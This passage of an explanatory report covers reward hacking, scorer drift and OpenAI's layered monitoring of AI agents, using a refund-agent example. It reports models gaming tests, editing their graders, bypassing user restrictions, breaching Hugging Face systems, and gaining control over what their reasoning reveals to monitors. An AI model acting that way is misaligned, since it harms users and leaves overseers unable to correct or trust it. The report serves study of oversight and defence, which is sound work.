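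For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training, and seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining doubt is about rare events. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, that would be about 15 in every million trajectories. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the model received a lower reward each time, it might learn not to mention the goal while the rest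 of its reasoning, and so the overall measure, stayed the same. Such a small share could still matter in a very large training run. The reviewer thought it unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%, that training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

Anthropic has made the same type of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time.

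OpenAI's finding and Yan and Hewitt's can both be right, because they concern different causes at very different strengths. Yan and Hewitt rewarded the wrong output throughout training and asked whether the reasoning revealed the resulting hack. OpenAI asked whether letting some graders read the reasoning had made it less informative. Even if that exposure did no harm, a faulty reward on outputs could still make a model's reasoning uninformative. A steady average also doesn't mean that a monitor would catch any particular hack. A developer that has kept graders from reading the reasoning during training should therefore still test whether its monitor catches hacks.

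### Pressure without training

Selection alone can reduce quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell when the proxy was used to choose among too many responses, even though the language model never changed.

Pan and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can also begin to hack a reward during use, as it repeatedly adjusts to feedback on its own output. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*, because the change depends on what the model has read in the session. The change usually disappears when the session ends, unless the system saves a record of the session and supplies it to later ones.

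*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in programming. A model wrote a program, then revised it over several turns, each time after receiving the result of one failed test. The researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 problems, so that a correct program would fail both. The other tests stayed correct, and a separate hidden set of tests measured whether the program worked.

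All six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote worse programs as the turns went on. For most, the largest drop in quality came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had steadily improved its programs when the tests were right, but kept making them worse when the answers were swapped. GPT-5 tended to break a program after a wrong test and repair it after a correct one.

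The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the harmful changes after its classifications matched theirs on 47 of 50 examples. Obvious tricks were rare for most models. More often, a model treated its first reading of the problem as mistaken and began solving a different problem. "Hacking" may be a harsh word for this, since a programmer would also usually trust a failed test. The damage is the same either way, and these changes are harder to spot than tricks.

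Ordinary training on programming problems raised the number of these changes that the judge found from 61 to 196 in one small model and from 229 to 855 in another. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training, the numbers fell to 119 and 85. The second model then improved its programs despite the swapped answers, and its success rate rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the session. But it did slightly worse on a separate benchmark because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback in general.

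Agents can also learn a hack from examples. Many systems show an agent past work that passed the checks. Hu and colleagues gave new agents passing programs written by an agent that had learned to hack the flawed tests, then had the new agents work on different problems. 51.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were confirmed hacks after three examples, and 84.9% after ten. For the newer Claude Opus 5, the figures were 15.1% and 17.4%, and for GPT-5.5 they stayed below 1%.

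No weights changed in any of these agents. The hacks spread most easily where honest solutions were scarce. On the full set of problems, genuine solutions usually diluted the hacked ones as agents passed their work along a chain, but on hard problems the hacking could persist or grow after the original agent had left. Hu and colleagues had deliberately given that agent the knowledge and training it needed to hack, so the results don't show how often such agents arise by accident. They are still a reason for the shop to have staff read the conversations it uses as examples instead of taking the ones with the highest scores.

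### A gate that returns its score to the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $54 without asking the customer. The gate blocks the payment and returns the score, −1.3, and the threshold, −1. The agent can correct the fault by asking the customer to confirm, or it can reword its message until the score reaches −1. If the scorer reads only the messages, either response may get the refund through, and the shop's log will record both as successful corrections.

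Letting an agent retry after seeing its score can change its behaviour more than picking the best of n drafts can. Picking the best of n makes any given output at most n times as likely, but this limit depends on the agent writing each draft without knowing how the others scored. If the agent sees the score before it tries again, it may write something it would almost never have written otherwise.

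False alarms make the problem worse. By the shop's earlier figures, nearly 99% of its scorer's flags are mistakes. If the agent received every flag as feedback, most of them would push it to change something that was already right. This resembles Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which a correct program could fail only tests that were themselves incorrect. After enough false warnings, the refund agent might start asking customers to confirm three times, or stop offering refunds they are owed.

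The warnings from AgentLTL and ProbGuard showed that feedback isn't always harmful. They named a rule or a risk, and software could check whether the agent's actions complied. The refund gate could do the same by withholding the score and returning the message "no confirmation on record for this order". It should then look for the customer's click in the shop's own systems, where the agent's wording has no effect. One retry is probably enough before the case goes to staff.

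The shop can also measure whether returning the score does harm. It could return the score to the agent in a random half of the blocked cases and send the rest straight to staff. Staff would then judge the final result of every case without knowing which half it came from. Comparing retried cases with ordinary ones would be misleading, because the retried cases already looked bad when they were blocked. The shop should also keep each first draft's score, because later scores partly reflect the agent's reaction to the gate.

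### Keeping one scorer apart

A *held-out* scorer is the second scorer, which the shop keeps out of the agent's training, selection and correction. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of monitoring to developers who train with lie detectors. They also advise using a detector with a recall above 90%, preferring training methods that involve less exploration, and keeping the model close to an honest starting point. Their experiments varied those three conditions but not the held-out monitoring, which they suggest as a precaution.

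Part of the case for a separate check is that researchers use one to detect over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had the gold model, Yan and Hewitt had the correct reward, and Hu and colleagues kept a stricter set of checks for auditing only. When Hu and colleagues described the flaws in their tests to the models in the prompt, training would have looked successful without the strict checks. The share of programs that passed the flawed tests rose during training, while the share that passed the strict checks stayed near zero.

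A shop has no correct reward to hold back as a check, so it would have to use another imperfect scorer, which may share the main scorer's errors. Staff could instead judge a small monthly sample against the payment records. This would be a more independent check, but the sample would contain few examples of a rare fault.

There is also a practical objection to keeping a scorer held out. Suppose it finds 50 unconfirmed refunds that the main scorer passed. The shop must either knowingly leave the fault in place or train the agent on those refunds, in which case the scorer is no longer held out.

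The experiments give this objection some support, because training on known failures can work. Chen and colleagues cut one model's harmful changes by 90%, and a sufficiently accurate probe helped Cundy and Gleave train mostly honest models. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models alter the tests that graded their programs, and found that the models' internal activity along one direction rose with cheating. Lowering the reward during training for runs that scored high on this direction suppressed the cheating. They report that this worked more robustly than suppressing the same signal while the model was writing.

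The direction barely changed in models that trained without the penalty, whether or not they could cheat. The probe is therefore stable under ordinary training, but this doesn't show that it stays accurate after a model has trained against it. Wu and Tang also found that cheating depended on how hard it was to earn the reward honestly. Both models tried to cheat early on, failed, turned to solving the problems, and went back to cheating when they solved too few. On easier problems, one of them never went back to cheating. For the refund agent, it may therefore be better to fix an unclear policy or a missing tool than to fix the score.

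The shop can correct most known failures without training on the held-out score. It can write to the 50 customers immediately, since fixing one case doesn't change the agent. If the failures share a cause, such as the agent taking "OK" for a confirmation, staff can write a rule for it, or collect new comparisons of similar cases and add them to the main scorer's training data. The agent then learns from a fault that people have understood. Some information from the held-out scorer still reaches the agent, because that scorer's flags determined which cases staff looked at, but much less than if every score were used in training.

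Even choosing between versions of the agent makes the scorer less independent. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score. In the simple model where quality and error vary equally, the winner has an average score of 2.6 but an average true quality of 1.3. Choosing this way is still worthwhile, and it exerts far less pressure than thousands of training steps would. But the shop should no longer quote 2.6 as an independent measurement, and should test the chosen version on fresh conversations with a scorer or reviewers that had no part in the choice.

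A serious failure can justify using the held-out scorer directly, for example if the agent has begun to send money to the wrong accounts and nothing else detects it reliably. The shop would then have to treat that scorer as part of the training system and build a replacement from new labels. This may be manageable occasionally, but a shop that does it every month is in effect training on its held-out scorers, with a delay.

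## Experiments on scores that go out of date

A score can lose its meaning even if nobody pushes the agent towards higher scores. After the refund shop sets its threshold, the agent may change, for example if the shop moves it to a newer language model that writes longer messages than any in the reward model's training data. The agent's tasks may change if the shop starts selling blenders and some arrive broken. People's preferences or the company's rules may change, as in the earlier example of a shorter return period. The reward model itself may also change if the shop retrains it and the new version scores short replies half a point lower.

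Each change needs a different fix. Most of the experiments simulate the change or measure it during training rather than following an agent through months of use, so they are better evidence of how a scorer can fail than of how long it takes to fail.

### A reward model fitted to an older agent

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes over-optimisation to the growing difference between the agent's outputs and those in the reward model's training data. No reward model can reproduce human judgement perfectly on every output, so training minimises the model's errors on the outputs in its data, which come from an earlier version of the agent.

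Suppose messages to customers improve up to 100 words and get worse after that, and a simple reward model can only fit a straight line to quality against length. If it is trained on an old agent's messages of 40 to 80 words, the line slopes upwards. A new agent that writes 150 to 200 words will get its best scores for its longest and worst messages. Training on a million more comparisons of the old agent's messages would still produce an upward slope.

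Statisticians call an estimate *inconsistent* if it doesn't approach the right answer as the data grow. Let L_new(θ) be the average penalty that a reward model with settings θ receives on comparisons of the new agent's outputs. If θ_old are the best settings for the old agent's outputs and θ_new the best for the new agent's, then

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

More data from the old agent can't close this gap. It would disappear only if the reward model could match people's preferences exactly.

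The direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the new agent's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the new agent's behaviour. For a comparison of outputs A and B,

weight = (P_new(A) × P_new(B)) / (P_old(A) × P_old(B))

where P is the probability that each agent writes that output. If the new agent is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times. In the straight-line example, the old agent's few long messages would count most and tilt the line downwards. But if the old agent never wrote a long message, there would be nothing to reweight.

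They tested this on language models trained to write summaries. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, they used a larger reward model in place of people. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the smaller reward model on the original comparisons with new weights. The table shows how often the final model's summaries beat reference summaries.

| Language model | Ordinary training | With correction |
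|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |

The gains on a chatbot task were only about three points. The researchers repeated the summary experiment with different random seeds only for the smallest model.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from reweighting. Each time the method replaced the reward model, it also changed the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, measuring distance from the latest version instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The penalty could therefore account for about two thirds of the improvement.

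The weighting was also much weaker than the correction in the theory. Raw weights for long texts vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The weights still had some effect because the raw weights of some texts differ by much more than a factor of a million.

A shop would struggle to copy the method because it requires the probability that each agent, old and new, would write each recorded message, and a company that rents its agent from a provider often can't get these probabilities. But the theory still gives the shop a reason to collect new comparisons whenever it changes the agent, however many old ones it has.

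Scores can stay accurate even when the agent changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to solve maths problems. The reward came from a judge model with about 27 billion parameters, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 answers from four other models and then froze it. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, they compared the judge's average probability with the share of answers that were correct, using an answer key the judge was never given.

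The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true fraction of correct answers throughout. For example, if 70% of the answers were right, its estimate would have been about 65%. Reward hacking would have pushed the estimate up relative to the true fraction, which did not happen. A second judge, built on the same model but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, stayed 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

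This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable case. The judge was far larger than the model it scored, and each reward was used in only one short run of 100 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

The judge's training used no human preferences, so the result may not apply to an ordinary reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of answers. When they converted its scores directly into probabilities, it predicted 90% where the true rate was 47%. Calibrating it on 100 labelled answers reduced its *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual rates, from 0.455 to 0.073. They didn't train a model against it, so the experiment doesn't show whether that calibration would have lasted.

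### New kinds of request

The judge performed less well when the tasks changed. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the small model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

One likely cause is that correct answers had become rarer. Among the maths answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. If only this share had changed, Bayes' rule would give the corrected odds:

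new odds = stated odds × (0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64)

A stated probability of 50% means odds of 1, which become odds of 0.36, or a probability of 27%. This would also explain why the judge was slightly too pessimistic on the full set of problems, where the small model was probably right much more than 36% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to refunds. Suppose a wave of fraud raises the share of bad sessions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the new frauds look like the old ones. A session that a well-calibrated scorer rated 10% likely to be bad before the wave is now about 53% likely to be bad. The scorer and the agent haven't changed, so the session would still score 10%, and a threshold of 20% would miss it.

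Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but haven't tried this. On programming problems, 100 new labels reduced the judge's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The shop would need many more labels, because its faults are rare. If one session in 1,000 is bad, 100 randomly chosen sessions have a 90% chance of including no bad ones.

Unlabelled examples of a new task are easier to get than labelled ones. If the shop opens in Thailand, it will soon have thousands of Thai conversations, even if nobody has judged them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from the old task and unlabelled text from the new one. One part of the model learns to use the model's internal representations to tell which task a text comes from. The rest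 learns to make the representations of the two tasks indistinguishable and to predict the labelled preferences. If this works, the model judges Thai conversations by the same features as English ones.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on a model with 2 billion parameters, measuring accuracy for the first three changes below and rank correlation with human ratings for the last.

| Change of task | Old labels only | DIAL |
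|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 |
| Tidy text to real internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 |
| Short arguments to long student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 |

For the new languages, DIAL did as well on average as a model trained on labels in those languages, but both were wrong about a third of the time. For the essays, two simpler methods did slightly better than DIAL, and a model trained on labelled essays scored 0.855. Translation mostly preserves the reasons for a preference, whereas a good essay needs qualities that a short argument may not have.

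For refunds, the shop would have to decide which of these cases a new task resembles. Wu and Choudhury's theoretical guarantee assumes one standard of quality for both tasks. If Thai law requires a different kind of confirmation, the reward model won't learn that from unlabelled conversations, and training it to treat the two countries alike could hide the difference.

### Preferences that reverse

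What customers want may change even if the agent and the requests stay the same. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) simulated this with ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models. They trained a small reward model on half of each person's data, then reversed some people's ratings, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The system then had to choose one of four recorded responses for each request, and was given only the rating of the one it chose.

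The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten rounds.

| People with reversed ratings | Random choice | No updating | Ordinary updating | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

When three quarters of the people had changed their preferences, using the old reward model was worse than choosing at random. Ordinary updating produced most of the recovery. However, this method always chose the response with the highest predicted rating, so there was little chance of detecting that someone now liked a response with a low predicted rating.

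PEARL tries uncertain options more often for people whose ratings have recently surprised it. It picks the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × recent error × uncertainty

After each rating, the recent error is updated to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the latest error. Suppose response A has a predicted rating of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and response B has a predicted rating of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With a recent error of 0.1, A scores higher, at 0.72 to B's 0.58. If the person's next rating differs from the prediction by 0.6, the recent error rises to 0.45, and B scores higher, at 0.86 to A's 0.79.

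PEARL also raises its uncertainty about the type of response it got wrong, while keeping what it has learned about other types. Without this feature, its average rating in the 50% test fell from 0.641 to 0.616. When no ratings had changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and ordinary updating scored 0.684, so the extra exploration lowered its score very little.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate the method with preferences that change only partly, such as those of a person who now wants more detail but still cares about accuracy. Yet their test completely reverses a person's ratings. Real changes are likely to be smaller and harder to detect.

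PEARL chooses responses rather than monitoring an agent. A gate can't safely explore in the same way, because it would have to let through refunds that look fraudulent to find out whether such refunds still are. It can send some of them to staff instead. Customers' ratings shouldn't override the shop's policy, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that breaks it.

Changes to the policy are easier to handle because the shop knows when they happen and can update its software rules the same day. Before it retrains the reward model, it should remove or relabel comparisons in which the old return period decided the winner.

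### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score but usually not the order of the scores, while retraining can change both. Recalibrating may be enough if the reward model still ranks bad refunds below good ones, but no new threshold will correct a model that ranks late refunds above timely ones.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared the two repairs on real changes over time, though not on a reward model. The study used decision trees to predict defaults among 1.35 million loans, and tested the predictions on each year from 2010 to 2018. *Ranking accuracy* in the table is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen loan that defaulted as riskier than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Instability* is the average yearly change in ranking accuracy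 plus the average yearly change in calibration error. The study assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibrating costs one.

| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Repair only after enough drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

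Yearly recalibration improved the probabilities nearly as much as yearly retraining did, but it did not improve the ranking, and it made performance less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suspect that the corrections were too sensitive to noise. Another possible cause is delay, because each year's correction was based on the previous year's loans.

The last policy measured how much the loan applications had changed. After moderate drift it recalibrated if the probabilities had become poor, and after severe drift it retrained. In nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice, yet kept more than half of the improvement in ranking. (At the stated prices this should cost 7 units. The other 5 may be the initial training, which the researchers didn't charge to the model they left alone.)

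The claim that occasional repairs give the steadiest performance is weakly supported. The researchers seem to have picked the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they report results, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The range for the unchanged model doesn't include its measured instability, probably because the method shuffles the years and instability depends on their order. The study also assumes that every outcome is known by the end of the year, but some loans default after that, just as some customers dispute a refund months later.

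### An alarm for small shifts

The shop needs to notice a change before it can choose a repair. A drop of one standard deviation in the daily average score is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation, but a *cumulative-sum alarm* can reveal it by adding up the drops from day to day.

The shop first works out the normal daily average and its standard deviation from a period in which staff found nothing unusual. Suppose these are 0.80 and 0.05. A day that averages 0.73 is then 1.4 standard deviations below normal. Each day the software updates a running sum:

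new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's shortfall − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an *allowance*, which makes the sum drift back towards zero when scores are normal. The alarm goes off when the sum passes 5. In this example, the true average has fallen by one standard deviation:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
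| Sum | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

No single day is 2 standard deviations below normal, but the alarm goes off on day 10. A second sum can track rises, which may be a sign of reward hacking. With both sums running, the alarm detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days on average and gives a false alarm about once every 465 days. Running only one sum roughly halves the rate of false alarms. An alarm that triggers only when a single day is more than 3 standard deviations from normal would take about 44 days to detect the same shift.

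These figures assume that daily averages are normally distributed and independent from day to day. Real conversations may follow a weekly pattern, so the shop should compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks. It could also lower the limit to 4, which catches the shift in about 8 days but causes a false alarm about every 168 days.

PEARL's error tracker reacts much faster, often after one surprising rating. But its adjustment for surprising errors happens in about 40% of interactions. That frequency works for software that adjusts itself, but staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off so often.

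An alarm on average scores will also miss an increase in rare faults. If bad sessions rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and each scores two points lower than a good one, the daily average falls by 0.002. That is 0.04 standard deviations, far too little for this alarm to detect. The shop would need staff to review individual sessions.

### Working out what changed

A lower average score may not mean the agent has got worse. In the earlier example of a reward model with a different scale for each product, properly confirmed refunds scored 2.0 for bottles and −0.5 for blenders. If blenders grow from 20% to 40% of refunds, the average falls from 1.5 to 1.0 even if the agent handles every case correctly. Steady scores can mislead too, because a reward model that hasn't been updated for a new rule won't trigger the alarm when the agent breaks it.

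The shop can check whether recent conversations are really worse by having staff label them. If staff approve as many as before while the scores fall, the agent is probably fine and the meaning of the scores has changed. To find the cause, the shop can keep a *fixed reference set* of perhaps 300 old conversations, with their original scores and staff verdicts, and use it in three tests.

| What moves | Likely change |
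|---|---|
| The current scorer gives the stored conversations different scores | The scorer |
| Staff give the stored conversations different verdicts | Preferences or rules |
| The current agent handles the stored requests differently, as rated by the old scorer | The agent |
| None of these, but scores on live conversations have shifted | The tasks |

The scorer test is the easiest to run, and the shop can repeat it every night. It would also reveal whether a provider had updated the shop's rented judge without notice. The staff test is noisier. If reviewers disagree about one case in ten, as in the web-agent benchmark, about 30 of 300 verdicts might differ even if nobody's standards had changed. The shop should therefore look for disagreements that cluster, for example on refunds after day 14. The agent test needs simulated customers, which have the weaknesses that Seshadri and colleagues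 found.

Several things may change at once, particularly if the shop launches a new agent and a new policy on the same day. Leaving a few weeks between planned changes gives the alarm time to respond to each.

When the shop updates the scorer, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations. The new version may be better at scoring blender refunds but worse at scoring bottle refunds. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, calls this problem *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp decline on earlier tasks after a model trains on new ones. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. The reference set must stay out of that mixture, or the results on it will overstate how good the new scorer is.

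After a planned change, the shop also has to reset the alarm's normal level. If it routinely does this every month, it can miss a slow decline. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations a month would rarely trigger the alarm before the next reset, but after a year the average would be 2.4 standard deviations lower. The shop should also compare each month with the original level, using the original scorer for as long as that scorer can still run.

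## Monitoring of agents in live use

OpenAI continuously checks its own agents and described these checks several times in 2026. Its accounts show how a plan like the refund shop's performs on real tasks, although OpenAI scores its agents with prompted judges and activation probes rather than reward models. Nearly all the figures come from OpenAI itself.

### A judge that reads coding sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work agents do for its staff. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. The system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups.

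OpenAI said the main problem was overeagerness. Agents worked around restrictions to finish what a user had asked for, especially when the request accidentally encouraged it. The company said it had found no real case of an agent sabotaging work, pursuing a hidden plan or deliberately underperforming.

Readers objected that the monitor was judging models like itself, and that a model with hidden aims might not report itself. A researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that OpenAI had to watch for collusion and measure it, but still thought the strongest models made the best monitors for now, partly because the usual problem was an excessive focus on completing the task. Several monitors, including older models, also reviewed each run. But models from the same developer may miss the same problems, which would make the extra reviews less useful.

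Another objection was that OpenAI's validation of the monitor was a weak test. OpenAI had reported that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported themselves, plus others, but employees mostly notice obvious faults. If there are 200 bad runs and employees report the 20 most blatant, a monitor that catches those 20 and 40 of the other 180 passes the test with a recall of only 30%.

The researcher replied that a model would first have to work out how to evade the monitor, and that the monitor would probably detect the plan because models seemed unable to control what their chain of thought revealed. Deliberate attacks on the monitor were still a high priority for future tests. This argument was somewhat weaker by October, when OpenAI said that its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026),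 a Spanish-language news report.

Coverage may also have been lower than the stated figure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested the system in the summer and found that about 10% of the coding traffic the system was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If bad runs were as common in the unreviewed traffic as in the rest, even a perfect judge would have caught only about 90% of them overall.

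### From single actions to whole runs

In July, OpenAI reported problems with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a limited group of employees was using it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes did things its users hadn't authorised. OpenAI paused access because its pre-release tests hadn't revealed this behaviour.

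The existing controls judged actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. But a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $50 without permission, and a customer complains three times about a $60 order. Three refunds of $25 are each under the limit, but together they exceed the price of the order. The shop could write a rule that limits the total refunded on each order, but nobody can list every harmful combination in advance for open-ended work that lasts for days.

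OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better.

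A pause is a mild response, since the user can resume the work with little lost. But the user, who wants the task finished, is also the one who decides whether to resume. Users can tell whether an agent has broken a restriction they set themselves, but they may be poor judges of a risk to the company. For the refund shop, leaving the decision to the user would be like asking a customer to approve a payment that looks fraudulent.

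OpenAI restored limited access after replaying earlier failures with the new safeguards, which missed only cases that it considered minor. It said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. How reassuring this is depends on the number of sessions and the monitor's recall. If a fraction p of n sessions is bad and the monitor has recall R, the chance of detecting none is about exp(−n × p × R). That chance falls to 5% when

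p = 3 / (n × R)

OpenAI did not report the number of sessions or the recall. With 10,000 sessions and a recall of 50%, for example, a month without detections would still be compatible with up to six bad sessions in every 10,000.

The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, approved of the pause but was troubled that such a step counted as good news. An OpenAI employee quoted in the post had welcomed the company's willingness to withdraw a popular system even though doing so hurt its own work. The blogger worried more that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". This concern applies most directly to the new training, which may remove the failures that OpenAI has noticed and leave others. A monitor that developers don't use in training is less exposed to this problem.

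### The layered system of October 2026

Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to Diario TI, OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. A more accurate scorer wouldn't have fixed this gap in coverage.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system with four automated layers. The first needs little enough computing power to run widely, and the later ones use more of it on fewer cases.

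| Layer | Scorer | Evidence | Next step if suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The agent's internal activity | Layer 1 |
| 1 | A language model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | Layer 2 |
| 2 | An investigating agent | Available history, plus code it runs in isolation | Layer 3 or an alert to staff |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Conversation records, network logs, system data and past incidents | An alert to staff |

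OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

The refund shop's scorer flags 5,065 of 100,000 sessions and misses 30 bad ones among the other 94,935. A 5% sample of those unflagged sessions gives the judge about 4,750 more to read, nearly doubling its work. On average the sample includes only 1.5 of the 30 missed sessions, but there is a 79% chance that it includes at least one. If the judge recognises it as bad, the shop learns that its scorer misses some bad sessions. The shop can also multiply the number found by 20 for a rough estimate of how many the scorer missed.

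Random sampling is much weaker against a fault that happens only once, because there is a 95% chance that the sample will miss it. A new kind of fault has to occur 14 times before the sample is more likely than not to include it. NDTV Profit reports that traffic from reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models and from internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1.

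For this traffic, the layer 1 reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent working alone may go a long time between these points, and OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

Layer 2 can investigate whether the suspicious behaviour has an innocent explanation. An agent that probes a server may be doing exactly what a security test requires, so the investigating agent can look up the test's purpose and reconstruct what happened. OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, while the alignment investigator also collects behaviour that is worth studying but poses no immediate danger.

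Layer 3 runs only on sensitive work, including internal coding, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the conversation with other records, so it can correct errors that the earlier layers make because they lack information. The refund shop's record of button clicks would serve the same purpose.

OpenAI tries not to train agents against these checks. If a training run triggers a monitor, the run keeps its reward and stays in the training data, so training does not penalise the agent for revealing misconduct in its reasoning. But misconduct that earned a high reward also keeps it, and training will strengthen that behaviour unless the developers correct the task or reward that favoured it.

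Some pressure to avoid flags may remain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue, change or stop a run. A run with fewer flags may therefore be more likely to continue, whether the model behaves better or is harder to monitor. This pressure is much weaker than it would be if each unflagged answer were rewarded, but it resembles the pressure created when the shop chooses between versions of its agent by their held-out scores.

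By late October, the system covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also covered most uses of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, claims coverage of all internal deployments that use tools and most other internal and external settings.

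Customers get a more limited version of the monitor. It doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers, but where the software allows, it can pause a conversation and show the user what happened. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. Diario TI reports that this version covers tool-using requests through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not another, and that promises not to retain customers' data can limit what the monitor reads. A shop that rents its agent shouldn't assume that the provider is watching for bad refunds.

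### An alert in September

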